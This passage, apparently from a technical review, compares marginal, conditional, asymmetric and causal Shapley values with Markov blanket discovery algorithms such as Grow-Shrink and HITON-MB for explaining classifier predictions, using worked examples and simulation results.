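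If x₂ differs from x₁ in 1% of cases, the output's only blanket is {x₁}. The conditional value of x₂ falls only from 0.25 to 0.245. However, only about ten rows in a table of 1,000 would show which feature the model uses. Varying the two inputs independently makes it obvious which one the model uses, because x₁ and x₂ then differ in half the artificial cases.

### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues prefer marginal values because they measure the effects of interventions on the inputs. If x_T stands for the known inputs and X_R for the rest, then

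E[output | do(x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_R)],

where "do" marks an intervention. The right-hand side is the marginal version's expected output. It requires no knowledge of how the features cause one another in the world.

A feature that the model ignores therefore always gets a marginal value of zero, but a feature that the model uses can get zero too. In a linear model, the marginal value of a feature is its coefficient times its difference from the average, β · (x − μ). If the model relies on age more than on any other feature, age is in the output's Markov blanket, but a patient of exactly average age still gets a marginal value of zero for age.

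Conditional values give credit to features the model does not use whenever those features are correlated with ones it does use. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calculates this for a linear model with two standardised features with correlation ρ. If the model ignores the first feature and gives the second a coefficient of β, the first feature's conditional value is ρβx₁/2. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index received conditional credit even though it was not an input.

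Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach mistakes correlation for causation and should be abandoned. The criticism is right if a user reads the value as the effect of changing an input, but it doesn't apply if the user only wants to know how much information a feature carries about the output.

The experiments in favour of marginal Shapley values are less informative than they look. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a lending platform. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking. In this kind of model, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly its marginal value, so the marginal ranking was bound to produce the faster fall. Janzing and colleagues also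 tested linear models, and judged both versions of Shapley values against that same quantity, β · (x − μ).

### The case for conditional values

Conditional values can reveal indirect influence. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but the average marginal value of sex fell to zero. The two networks had similar conditional values. An auditor who saw only the marginal values might have concluded that the penalty had removed a bias, although nearly all the predictions were unchanged.

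If the analyst varies the inputs independently, the output's blanket also fails to reveal that a network infers sex from other columns, because such a network does not need the column for sex and the blanket omits it. But a conditional value above zero does not prove that a model uses other features as a stand-in for sex, since any feature correlated with both sex and income could produce it.

For an accurate model, conditional values also describe the outcome. If the classifier returns exact probabilities, its expected output given only the sneezing is the probability of flu among patients who sneeze. Frye and colleagues checked this connection with a random forest that predicts LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and divided the accuracy among the features. The resulting values agreed with the conditional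 values of the original forest.

This is useful to a scientist who cares more about the outcome than the model. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values could still give credit to dropped genes.

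The other argument for conditional values is that they avoid impossible inputs. Marginal values are computed by combining the known features of one person with the remaining features of another. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driving licence. No such case appears in the training data, so the model's output for it may be arbitrary, but that output still counts towards the explanation.

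Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional values on simulated data with 20 features that normally agree, apart from some noise. In 1% of cases, the first five features disagreed with the other 15, and a classifier learned to detect these outliers perfectly. A top-N explanation with N = 5 should therefore list the first five features. The five features with the largest marginal values were a different set in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. The conditional values were wrong far less often. The marginal calculation mixes features from different cases, which breaks their normal agreement and creates artificial outliers.

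The dispute over conditional and marginal values remains open. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, defends conditional values for questions about information but accepts marginal values for questions about interventions. He notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, use marginal values by default.

Impossible inputs are also a problem for a Markov blanket learned from independently varied features. Suppose a lender's model uses a driving licence only for applicants under 16. The licence belongs to the blanket in the perturbed sample, although it never affects a real application. The opposite error is also possible. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates. If such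 a model handles the inputs in a perturbed sample as artificial, the blanket can omit the feature on which the model discriminates.

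## Shapley values changed to allow for redundancy or causal order

Some researchers have tried to fix Shapley values by keeping the gains from adding each feature but replacing the average of those gains. Others use a causal graph to choose the orders in which features are added or to fill in the values of missing features.

### The smallest gain instead of the average

In MinShap, Zheng and Raskutti replace the average with the minimum. The score of feature i is

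min ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

taken over all sets S of other features, where v is again predictive performance. A feature that adds nothing to even one set scores zero. In their chain from X₁ through X₂ and X₃ to the target, each variable equals the one before it plus noise of variance 1, and v is the amount of the target's variance that the known features explain.

| Order of arrival | Gain from X₁ | Gain from X₂ | Gain from X₃ |
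|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only X₃, the only variable in the Markov blanket, has a minimum above zero. MinShap also works in Ma and Tourani's first network, where the bystander S scores zero and each of the three risk factors scores 0.021.

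The existing method LOCO (leave one covariate out) estimates only the deciding term, the gain over all the other features. Zheng and Raskutti argue that LOCO's estimates are unreliable when features are strongly correlated, and that combining many orders makes the selection more stable. But combining orders also weakens the signal. In Ma and Tourani's network, a risk factor raises R² by 0.125 when it is added last, but by only 0.021 when it is added just after S, and MinShap has to detect the smaller increase.

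MinShap assumes that the outcome causes none of the features. This doesn't guarantee null monotonicity, but the method still selects the right features, which are the parents of the outcome. Under faithfulness, a parent has a positive gain when added to any set of other features, and any feature that isn't a parent adds nothing once all the parents are known.

If the outcome causes some features, MinShap keeps the outcome's parents and children but loses its spouses. Hay fever, a spouse of flu, scores zero because it explains nothing when it is added first. Sneezing alone explains 14.5% of the variance of flu, while sneezing and hay fever together explain 25.1%, so a doctor who relied on MinShap would lose more than two fifths of the variance the two features can explain. Zheng and Raskutti assume that the outcome causes no features, and they call this standard in machine learning because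 a model treats the outcome as a function of the features. But doctors often infer a disease from its symptoms, which it causes. The assumption is much safer when the target is the classifier's output, which has only parents.

Zheng and Raskutti tested MinShap on four simulated models with 20 features, of which eight or ten mattered. They drew 3,000 rows 100 times from each model and took the minimum over 50 random orders. MinShap was more accurate than LOCO and two other methods, and more consistent than LOCO. To measure consistency, they divided the number of features selected in both of two runs by the number selected in either. Averaged over pairs of runs, this ratio was between 0.78 and 0.98 for MinShap and between 0.67 and 0.74 for LOCO. LOCO's ratio rose to between 0.72 and 1.00 when they ran it repeatedly on random halves of the data and kept the features it selected most often. Its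 accuracy was then similar to MinShap's on three of the four models, although it took much longer to run. With small samples, LOCO did better than MinShap even without this repetition.

MinShap may drop too many features on the California house price data. With a random forest, it kept only latitude, longitude and median income. LOCO kept four more features and had a prediction error of 0.320, compared with 0.346 for MinShap. This 7% reduction in error suggests that the four extra features weren't redundant. With another type of model, the difference in error was less than 1%.

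MinShap users don't have to choose N. They do have to choose a significance level, because estimated gains are almost never exactly zero.

### Causes first or effects first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the average but let some orders count more than others:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) · ( v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i) ),

where the sum runs over all orders π and the weights w(π) add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. A user who knows some of the causal graph can allow only orders in which causes come before their effects, or only orders in which effects come first. The scores still add up to the same total, but two features with identical gains may now get different scores.

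The same formula can divide predictive performance in the chain and in Ma and Tourani's network, where S is an effect of the risk factors A, B and C.

| Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | Causes first | Effects first | MinShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ in the chain | 0.333 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ in the chain | 0.833 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₃ in the chain | 1.833 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A (also B and C) | 0.165 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.021 |
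| S | 0.255 | 0 | 0.563 | 0 |

Neither rule identifies the Markov blanket in both networks. Putting effects first gives all the credit in the chain to X₃, but it makes S look far more important than the risk factors. Putting causes first eliminates S, but it scores the redundant X₁ and X₂ as highly as X₃.

Putting causes first helps measure how much a feature matters through everything it influences. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict income from census data, and put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it carries information about marital status, occupation and working hours. If those features made sex redundant, a Markov blanket would omit it, so an auditor would not see this influence.

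The order should be reversed for a different question about fairness. Frye and colleagues simulated a college that admitted 62% of men and 38% of women only because more women applied to the more competitive department. When department was placed before gender, gender scored zero. In a second simulation, men also received more referrals, which the data didn't record, and gender got a positive score. With this order, gender's score measures what gender adds once the department is known, which comes close to testing whether gender belongs to the output's Markov blanket.

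The scores can depend heavily on the order that the user specifies. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, consider a classifier that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent features is present. When the output is 1, each feature gets a score of 0.25. If the user declares the first feature to be a cause of the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, even if the first has no effect on the second.

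### Interventions on the features in the world

Heskes and colleagues average over all orders, as in the ordinary Shapley value, but change how they fill in the missing features. Their expected output is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

Heskes and colleagues imagine intervening on the features themselves, which also changes anything those features cause, whereas Janzing and colleagues intervened only on the values entered into the program.

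In their example, a linear model returns βx₂ and ignores x₁. Both features have mean zero, and the expected value of x₂ given an observed x₁ is αx₁. The table gives the score of x₁ under four explanations for this relation. The score of x₂ is βx₂ minus the score of x₁.

| Why x₁ and x₂ are related | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric, causes first | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |
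| x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 | 0 |
| an unrecorded cause affects both | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| each affects the other | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |

The output's Markov blanket is x₂ in every row. Causal Shapley values give x₁ credit only when changing x₁ would change x₂, and therefore the output.

Heskes and colleagues applied the method to a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December. Both days were about 13°C, which is cool for October but mild for December. The marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, the asymmetric values attributed them mostly to season, and the causal values divided the attribution between season and temperature.

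The software package *shapr* (2025) computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values from a partial order of groups of features, so users don't need a complete causal graph. For causal values, the user also has to state which groups have unrecorded common causes.

Causal Shapley values can still mislead when a feature is a spouse of the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise blood glucose:

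glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0, 15% of patients have it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A large breakfast gets a negative score from both ordinary and causal Shapley values, as if it protected against diabetes. In fact, it explains away the high glucose.

To remove this effect, Martin and Haufe observe the feature they are scoring but intervene on the others. Setting someone's glucose from outside reveals nothing about what they ate or whether they have diabetes, so carbohydrates score zero. Zero is the right score for a patient who wonders whether breakfast affects their risk. But a doctor who measures a glucose level of 140 should put the probability of diabetes at 93% if the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrates, and at 2% if they ate 100. Carbohydrates therefore belong in the Markov blanket. The new method uses this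 information but counts it towards glucose's score, so a doctor who sees only the scores would not know to ask about breakfast.

### Learning the graph from the data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to avoid asking the user for causal knowledge. Their method begins with the PC algorithm, which connects every pair of variables and then removes the connection between any two that are independent given some set of others. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of the remaining arrows. Multiplying the strengths along each path from feature i to the outcome, and adding up the paths, gives the feature's total effect Wᵢ. The method calculates Shapley values with interventions, multiplies each by

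γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σ |Wⱼ|,

and rescales the results so that they add up to the output minus the base value. It assumes that the table includes all common causes, and it fills in missing features as if the relations between them were linear with normally distributed noise.

In one simulation, smoking and stress raised both the risk of lung cancer and coffee consumption. Coffee had no effect on the risk, so it is a bystander like S. Kernel SHAP gave it a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it zero. But Wᵢ measures effects on the outcome, not on the model's output, which the scores are supposed to explain. If a model predicted the risk from coffee alone, Causal SHAP would still give coffee zero and attribute the prediction to smoking and stress.

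In a second simulation, diet and sleep affected body mass index, which in turn affected heart risk. Body mass index alone is the Markov blanket of heart risk, but Causal SHAP gave sleep a score of 2.24. Ng and colleagues consider this a success because they want to credit indirect causes. They obtained their benchmark score of 3.64 by applying SHAP to a smaller set of features chosen from the true graph, so the test relies on the method they set out to improve.

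The tests on real patients are inconclusive. Ng and colleagues added features to a model from the highest score to the lowest, and measured how often the model ranked a patient with the disease above one without it. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP reached 0.8594 and the best competing method 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, the figures were 0.6271 and 0.6263. Repeated runs with the same method typically varied by about 0.02, far more than these differences. The test also measures only how well the top features predict the disease, which is weak evidence of whether they cause it.

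### Total influence or non-redundant information

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) uses a short chain in which a signal X causes M, which is X plus noise, and M causes Y, which is M plus noise. All three average 0.5, and the best prediction of Y is M. In the case to be explained, X and M are both 1.

When neither feature is known, the expected prediction is 0.5. Setting either X or M to 1 raises it to 1, and adding the other changes nothing. Conditional and causal Shapley values therefore both give each feature ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0 = 0.25, although M alone is the Markov blanket. The weights in Causal SHAP would not distinguish X from M either, because both have the same total effect on Y.

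The redundant feature can even get a larger attribution than the feature in the Markov blanket. If X is 1 but M is 0.8, X still gets 0.25, while M gets ½ · 0.3 + ½ · (−0.2) = 0.05. A top-N explanation with N = 1 would then list X and omit M, the only feature in the blanket.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the reader wants to know. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit on average, just as raising M does, so X deserves credit for its total influence. But M explains 0.35 of Y's variance of 0.45, and X explains no more of it once M is known. In Ng and colleagues' heart example, a patient who cannot directly change their body mass index needs to know about diet and sleep, but a clinic that has already measured body mass index learns nothing more about the risk by asking about diet and sleep.

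Urbaniak and colleagues think an explanation should at least distinguish direct from indirect causes, although they concede that ranking M above X is a convention. Their method compares the effect on the actual outcome of changing a variable with the effect of keeping it the same. It gives M 0.283 and X 0.249. They also point out that Shapley values explain only departures from the average, so if X and M are both 0.5, both score zero even though Y depends on them.

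### Selecting a set for one prediction

Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, select a set of features directly instead of scoring each one. For every image, their method looks for the k patches with the largest joint effect on the classifier's output. They measure this effect by the conditional mutual information

I(X_S ; Y | X_rest),

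which is the information about the output Y that would be lost if the patches in S were removed and the rest remained. This treats the patches as causally unconnected to one another.

The user still has to choose k, and the choice can change the explanation completely. For the flu classifier with two identical sneezing columns, the method would select hay fever with k = 1, because removing only one sneezing column loses nothing. With k = 2, it would select both sneezing columns and leave out hay fever. No choice of k would return a smallest sufficient set, which consists of hay fever and one sneezing column.

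Panda and colleagues tested how often a classifier returned the same label when given only the selected patches. For handwritten threes and eights, the labels agreed in 95.3% of cases with four of the 49 patches, compared with 94.2% for an earlier selection method, L2X. With eight patches, they agreed in 98.5%. For photographs of birds and trucks, the labels agreed in only 60% of cases with 20% of the pixels. Guessing between the two classes would give about 50%.

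Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, instead start by searching for the blanket, here the parents of the output, and give every other feature a score of zero. A parent's score is the change in the probability of the output when that feature changes and the other parents keep their values. For the patient who sneezes and has no hay fever, sneezing gets 0.471 − 0.024 = 0.447, and the absence of hay fever gets 0.471 − 0.111 = 0.360.

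This gives a set whose size the user doesn't choose and a ranking of its members, although Li and colleagues show only the five largest effects for each prediction in their census and credit examples. Unlike Shapley values, the scores don't add up to the output. They also depend on a correct search, because a parent it misses gets a score of zero however much the classifier relies on it.

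## Learning a Markov blanket from data: a test on 3,450 simulated tables

An explanation that names a Markov blanket can be no more accurate than the search that found the blanket. The examples so far started from a known causal graph, which shows the blanket directly. A hospital usually has only a table of patient data, so an algorithm has to infer the blanket from the table.

### Testing for independence

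Most of these algorithms rely on conditional independence tests. Such a test starts from the hypothesis that X and Y are independent given Z, and rejects it if it would make the observed data very unlikely. For features with only a few possible values, a common choice is the chi-square test, which sorts the rows into cells, one for each combination of values of X, Y and Z. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, give the number of rows to expect in a cell if the hypothesis is true:

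expected = (rows with this x and z) · (rows with this y and z) / (rows with this z).

The test statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all cells.

Among 1,000 patients who match the probabilities in the two-feature flu example exactly, 20 of the 200 with hay fever have flu, and so do 80 of the 800 without it. Both shares are 10%, so the statistic is 0 and the test finds no connection between flu and hay fever. Splitting the patients by sneezing changes the result.

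| Patients | Flu | No flu |
|---|---|---|
| Sneezing, hay fever | 18 | 144 |
| Sneezing, no hay fever | 64 | 72 |
| No sneezing, hay fever | 2 | 36 |
| No sneezing, no hay fever | 16 | 648 |

If flu and hay fever were independent given sneezing, we would expect about 45 patients in the top left cell, but there are 18. The statistic is now 49.1. Under independence it would exceed 5.99 in only 5% of samples, so the test rejects independence.

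A test that doesn't reject independence provides much weaker evidence. X and Y may be independent given Z, or the table may have too few rows to show that they are dependent. The algorithms treat both cases as independence, which is why they often leave out features that belong in the blanket.

### Grow-Shrink by hand

*Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods* (Margaritis and Thrun, 1999) introduced a simple algorithm called Grow-Shrink. The growing phase goes through the features repeatedly and adds to a set any feature that is dependent on the target given the features already in the set. When no more features qualify, the shrinking phase removes any feature that is independent of the target given the rest of the set.

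Suppose a clinic's table records whether each patient has hay fever, lives with a schoolchild, has had contact with a flu patient, and is sneezing. The target is flu, Grow-Shrink examines the features in that order, and every test result is correct.

| Phase | Feature examined | Other features collected | Related to flu, given those? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | hay fever | none | no | left out |
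| Growing | schoolchild | none | yes | added |
| Growing | contact | schoolchild | yes | added |
| Growing | sneezing | schoolchild, contact | yes | added |
| Growing | hay fever | schoolchild, contact, sneezing | yes | added |
| Shrinking | schoolchild | contact, sneezing, hay fever | no | removed |
| Shrinking | contact | sneezing, hay fever | yes | kept |
| Shrinking | sneezing | contact, hay fever | yes | kept |
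| Shrinking | hay fever | contact, sneezing | yes | kept |

After nine tests, one parent (contact), one child (sneezing) and one spouse (hay fever) remain, which is the correct blanket. Hay fever fails its first test because it is connected to flu only through explaining away, which requires sneezing to be in the collection already. If the algorithm had missed sneezing, it would have missed hay fever too, so a single wrong test can leave several variables out of the blanket.

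The schoolchild feature entered the collection only because it came before the contact feature on the list. This does no harm if the tests are perfect, since the shrinking phase removes it, but with real data every unnecessary feature in the collection makes the later tests less reliable.

### How IAMB, HITON-MB and IPC-MB differ

According to *Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery* (Tsamardinos and Aliferis, 2003), Grow-Shrink sorts the features once, by how strongly each is related to the target on its own. Spouses have little or no such relation, so they come near the end of the list, after many features that don't belong in the blanket. The paper's algorithm, IAMB, recalculates these strengths after each addition and adds the remaining feature most strongly related to the target. Once sneezing is in the collection, hay fever becomes strongly related to flu and can enter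 early.

Both algorithms test each feature given the entire collection, whereas HITON-MB uses smaller conditioning sets. It first looks only for the target's parents and children, and drops a candidate if it is independent of the target given some subset of the other candidates. It then looks for spouses among the parents and children of the features it has kept. A candidate counts as a spouse if it is independent of the target given some set, but becomes dependent on the target when the set also includes their shared child.

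Yu, Guo and colleagues (2019) report in *Causality-based Feature Selection* that the original HITON-MB could return the wrong blanket even with perfect tests, because it sometimes kept features that were neither parents nor children. Aliferis and colleagues corrected this with a symmetry check, which requires that if sneezing is a parent or child of flu, a search for the parents and children of sneezing must also find flu.

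IPC-MB also looks for parents and children before spouses, but it starts with all features as candidates and removes them. It first drops those that are independent of the target, then those that are independent given one other candidate, then given two, and so on. In the clinic's table, it would drop hay fever at once, and then the schoolchild, which is independent of the target given contact. It would add hay fever back later, as a parent of sneezing.

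Conditioning on smaller sets of features takes fewer rows but more tests, because there are many possible subsets to condition on. Twenty candidate features have more than a million subsets, whereas Grow-Shrink needs only a few tests per feature.

### Why the tests need so many rows

Suppose each feature can take four values, and a chi-square test compares two features given five others. The test has a cell for each of the 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations of values. Yu and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a reliable test needs an average of at least five rows per cell, which here means 81,920 rows. With 1,000 rows, the rule allows a test of two features given only one other if all of them have four values, or given five others if all are yes-or-no.

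An analyst explaining a classifier can get around this limit by generating more artificial inputs, whereas a hospital looking for the Markov blanket of a disease is limited to the patients it has. LIME's default perturbed sample of 5,000 rows allows conditioning on only two four-valued features, but most classifiers could label 81,920 rows quickly.

For continuous features, the usual choice is Fisher's Z test, which measures the correlation that remains between X and Y after accounting for the features in Z. With 1,000 rows and five features in Z, it can detect a remaining correlation of about 0.06. But it can miss nonlinear relations, and more flexible tests need more data. Averin and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and Peters that no test can control its rate of false alarms for all continuous distributions and still have any power to detect a dependence. A user therefore has to assume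 something about the form of the relations as well as faithfulness.

### What breaks the guarantee

Grow-Shrink finds the correct blanket if its tests make no errors and the data are faithful to a causal graph. Tsamardinos and Aliferis give an example where it fails because the data are not faithful. If the target is "yes" when exactly one of two independent features is present, and each is present half the time, neither feature is related to the target on its own. Grow-Shrink would add each feature only if the other were already in the collection, so it returns an empty set instead of both features. IAMB, HITON-MB and IPC-MB fail for the same reason.

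A relation close to this pattern can satisfy faithfulness and still make a search fail. In Ma and Tourani's second network, the target is likely when A and B agree and unlikely when they differ. If the table had no column for C, a test at the 5% level on 1,000 rows would detect A's own relation to the target only about a third of the time.

Copied features cause a different problem because they give the target several blankets. Near-copies do the same in practice if too few rows distinguish them. If five members of a blanket each have a near-copy, 2⁵ = 32 sets predict almost equally well. Grow-Shrink returns whichever set it reaches first, so reordering the columns can change the explanation.

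*Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) describes TIE*, an algorithm that looks for all the blankets. It finds one, removes some of its members from the table, and searches again. If the new set predicts the target as well as the original one, TIE* adds it to its list of blankets. The search becomes slow when there are many blankets. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* applied TIE* to gene activity data and found that its sets were reproducible in independent datasets, while those from earlier methods often were not.

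*Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults* treats the features shared by all the Markov blankets as the most plausible causes. This makes sense for survival, because a measurement taken beforehand can't be an effect of it. But the shared features may leave out a cause that has a copy. For example, the nurse's and the doctor's sneezing columns are identical, so neither is in every blanket, and the shared features don't include sneezing.

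When some causes are unmeasured, the blanket can include features that are not parents, children or spouses. Suppose a weak immune system makes both flu and cold sores more likely, and the clinic doesn't record it. Cold sores provide information about flu that no other column provides. Sunburn also triggers cold sores, so a patient with cold sores and sunburn is less likely to have a weak immune system than one with cold sores alone. Both features therefore belong in the blanket of flu. An algorithm that assumes no unmeasured common causes could find both, but it would label cold sores an effect of flu and sunburn a spouse.

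Such chains can be longer. In *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe graphs in which two variables are connected through several shared effects in a row. HITON-MB looks only two steps away from the target, so it can miss members at the far end of such a chain. Yu and colleagues describe M3B, an algorithm designed for unmeasured causes, but it is slow and also depends on error-prone tests. This problem does not arise for a classifier's output in a perturbed sample if the analyst varies all the classifier's inputs independently.

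### What the true blanket is worth

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) tested whether Markov blankets help with prediction. They generated 3,450 tables, collectively called SCM3K, each with 1,000 rows and between 40 and 1,000 features. For each table, they drew a random causal graph, turned its arrows into equations with added noise, and picked one variable as the target. They therefore knew each target's true blanket, which no one can know for certain in a real table.

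They then trained six regressors, which predict a number rather than a category, once on all the features and once on the true blanket alone. The table shows the median reduction in prediction error from using only the blanket.

| Regressor | How it works | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | linear formula with coefficients shrunk towards zero | 35% |
| Multilayer perceptron | neural network | 24% |
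| TabICL | neural network pre-trained on synthetic tables | 18% |
| TabPFN | neural network pre-trained on synthetic tables | 12% |
| XGBoost | combination of many decision trees | 4% |
| LASSO | linear formula that sets many coefficients to zero | 2% |

The full table contains all the information in the blanket, so this improvement comes entirely from having fewer columns. Each extra column requires the program to estimate another coefficient, and in a limited sample the estimate will not be exactly zero even if the column is redundant. Wan and colleagues calculate the cost for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed data. If the selected features include the whole blanket, the average squared error exceeds the best possible one by

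σ² · p / (n − p − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, p the number of features and n the number of rows. With 1,000 rows and a blanket of 40 features, the excess is about 4% of σ². If the program uses 200 features, the excess is 25%, and with 800 it is 402%.

LASSO and XGBoost gained little because they already leave many features unused. For the other regressors, the gain was small in tables with fewer than 200 features and largest in wide tables where most features were redundant. The form of the equations made little difference.

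### What the learned blankets were worth

Wan and colleagues then repeated the comparison with blankets learned from the data. They used Grow-Shrink, HITON-MB and GES, which searches for the causal graph with the best overall score. GES completed 99% of its runs with 40 features, 9% with 80, and none with 100. The table shows how the other two performed. A learned blanket "wins" if a regressor predicts better from it than from the full data table.

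| Features | Algorithm | Members found | Selected features that are members | Wins with ridge | Wins with XGBoost | Wins with TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 69.1% | 84.4% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 43.2% | 76.4% | 10.5% | 25.3% | 5.0% |
| 100 | Grow-Shrink | 61.0% | 71.1% | 35.4% | 43.8% | 39.1% |
| 100 | HITON-MB | 18.0% | 57.6% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
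| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 75.2% | 57.0% | 98.9% | 77.9% | 37.4% |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 48.5% | 81.8% | 58.0% | 55.8% | 1.1% |

With 200 features, HITON-MB found fewer than half of the blanket's members. It won at most 5% of the TabPFN tasks at each size, although the true blanket usually improved TabPFN's predictions.

Both algorithms found more members with 200 features than with 100, probably because Wan and colleagues gave the larger tables much sparser graphs. The graphs with up to 100 features contained 20% or 40% of all possible arrows, while the larger ones contained between 1% and 4%, so a typical variable in them had fewer direct causes and effects. The difficulty of learning a blanket seems to depend more on how many members it has than on how many features the table has.

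Wan and colleagues' conclusion that learned blankets "rarely beat the full feature set" holds for TabPFN, and for HITON-MB in the smaller tables. But Grow-Shrink beat the full set on about half of the ridge and XGBoost tasks in most of the smaller tables, and on nearly all of the ridge tasks with 200 features. The tests stopped at 200 features, the size at which the true blanket starts to be most useful. Wan and colleagues say that the algorithms exhausted the computing budget on larger tables, although both took only about eight seconds per table with 200 features.

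### A missed member costs more than an extra one

The usual measures of a blanket's accuracy penalize a missing member and a superfluous feature equally, but the two errors affect prediction differently. A superfluous feature only adds estimation error, which shrinks as the number of rows grows, whereas a missing member removes information that more rows can't restore.

Ma and Tourani's first network shows how large the difference can be. In this network, the risk factors A, B and C form the blanket of T, and the second disease S is redundant. The table gives the average squared error of a linear prediction from different sets of features.

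| Features used | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| A, B, C (the blanket) | 4 |
| A, B, C and the redundant S | 4, plus about 0.004 with 1,000 rows |
| A and B | 8 |
| A, B and S | 6 |

Leaving out C does about 1,000 times as much harm as including S. In the last row, S becomes useful once C is missing, because S contains a little information about C. If a search might have missed a member of the blanket, keeping a redundant feature can therefore make up for some of the lost information.

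Wan and colleagues removed members from the true blanket in their tables, or added redundant features to it, and measured the effect on prediction. Per feature, removing a member did more harm than adding a redundant feature in every case they report. The difference was especially large for LASSO, which ignores most redundant features, and it narrowed for ridge regression as tables grew. According to a formula fitted to the TabPFN results, a selection must contain about 80% of the blanket's members to beat the full table. Neither Grow-Shrink nor HITON-MB reached that level on average at any table size.

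The spouses alone account for much of the benefit. Wan and colleagues compared the true blanket with a set that contained only the target's parents and children. Without the remaining spouses, TabPFN lost between 10.8 and 20.9 percentage points, apparently of the reduction in error, on tables with 200 to 800 features. Ridge regression lost between 9.9 and 17.0 points across all table sizes. A method such as MinShap, which omits spouses even with perfect data, could therefore worsen predictions considerably when some features are effects of the outcome.

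It is unclear how well these figures apply to real tables. Random graphs may not resemble the causal relations in a hospital, and none of the simulated tables has unmeasured common causes. Wan and colleagues used fixed settings for the regressors instead of tuning them to each table. They tested only models that predict numbers, and a missing member of the blanket may affect a yes-or-no classifier less, because its answer changes only when the probability crosses a threshold.

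### Reading a learned blanket as an explanation

A learned blanket is more reliable about the features it contains than about those it omits. In the tables with 200 features, about 82% of the features that HITON-MB selected were true members, but it missed more than half of the true members. A doctor who reads such a list as an explanation can take most of its entries seriously, but cannot conclude that the other features are redundant, as they would be if the list were the true Markov blanket.

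Grow-Shrink made the opposite error in these tables. It found three quarters of the blanket's members, but 43% of the features it selected were not in the blanket. Many of these may have been selected by chance, since testing 180 redundant features at the 5% level produces about nine false positives.

The user can also influence the length of the list, because a stricter significance level for the tests usually shortens it. The user's choices affect the length in newer methods too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, train a neural network that finds a blanket without independence tests. It gives each feature a gate between 0 and 1, and a penalty closes the gates of features that the prediction doesn't need. The user sets the penalty's strength, which affects how many gates stay open.

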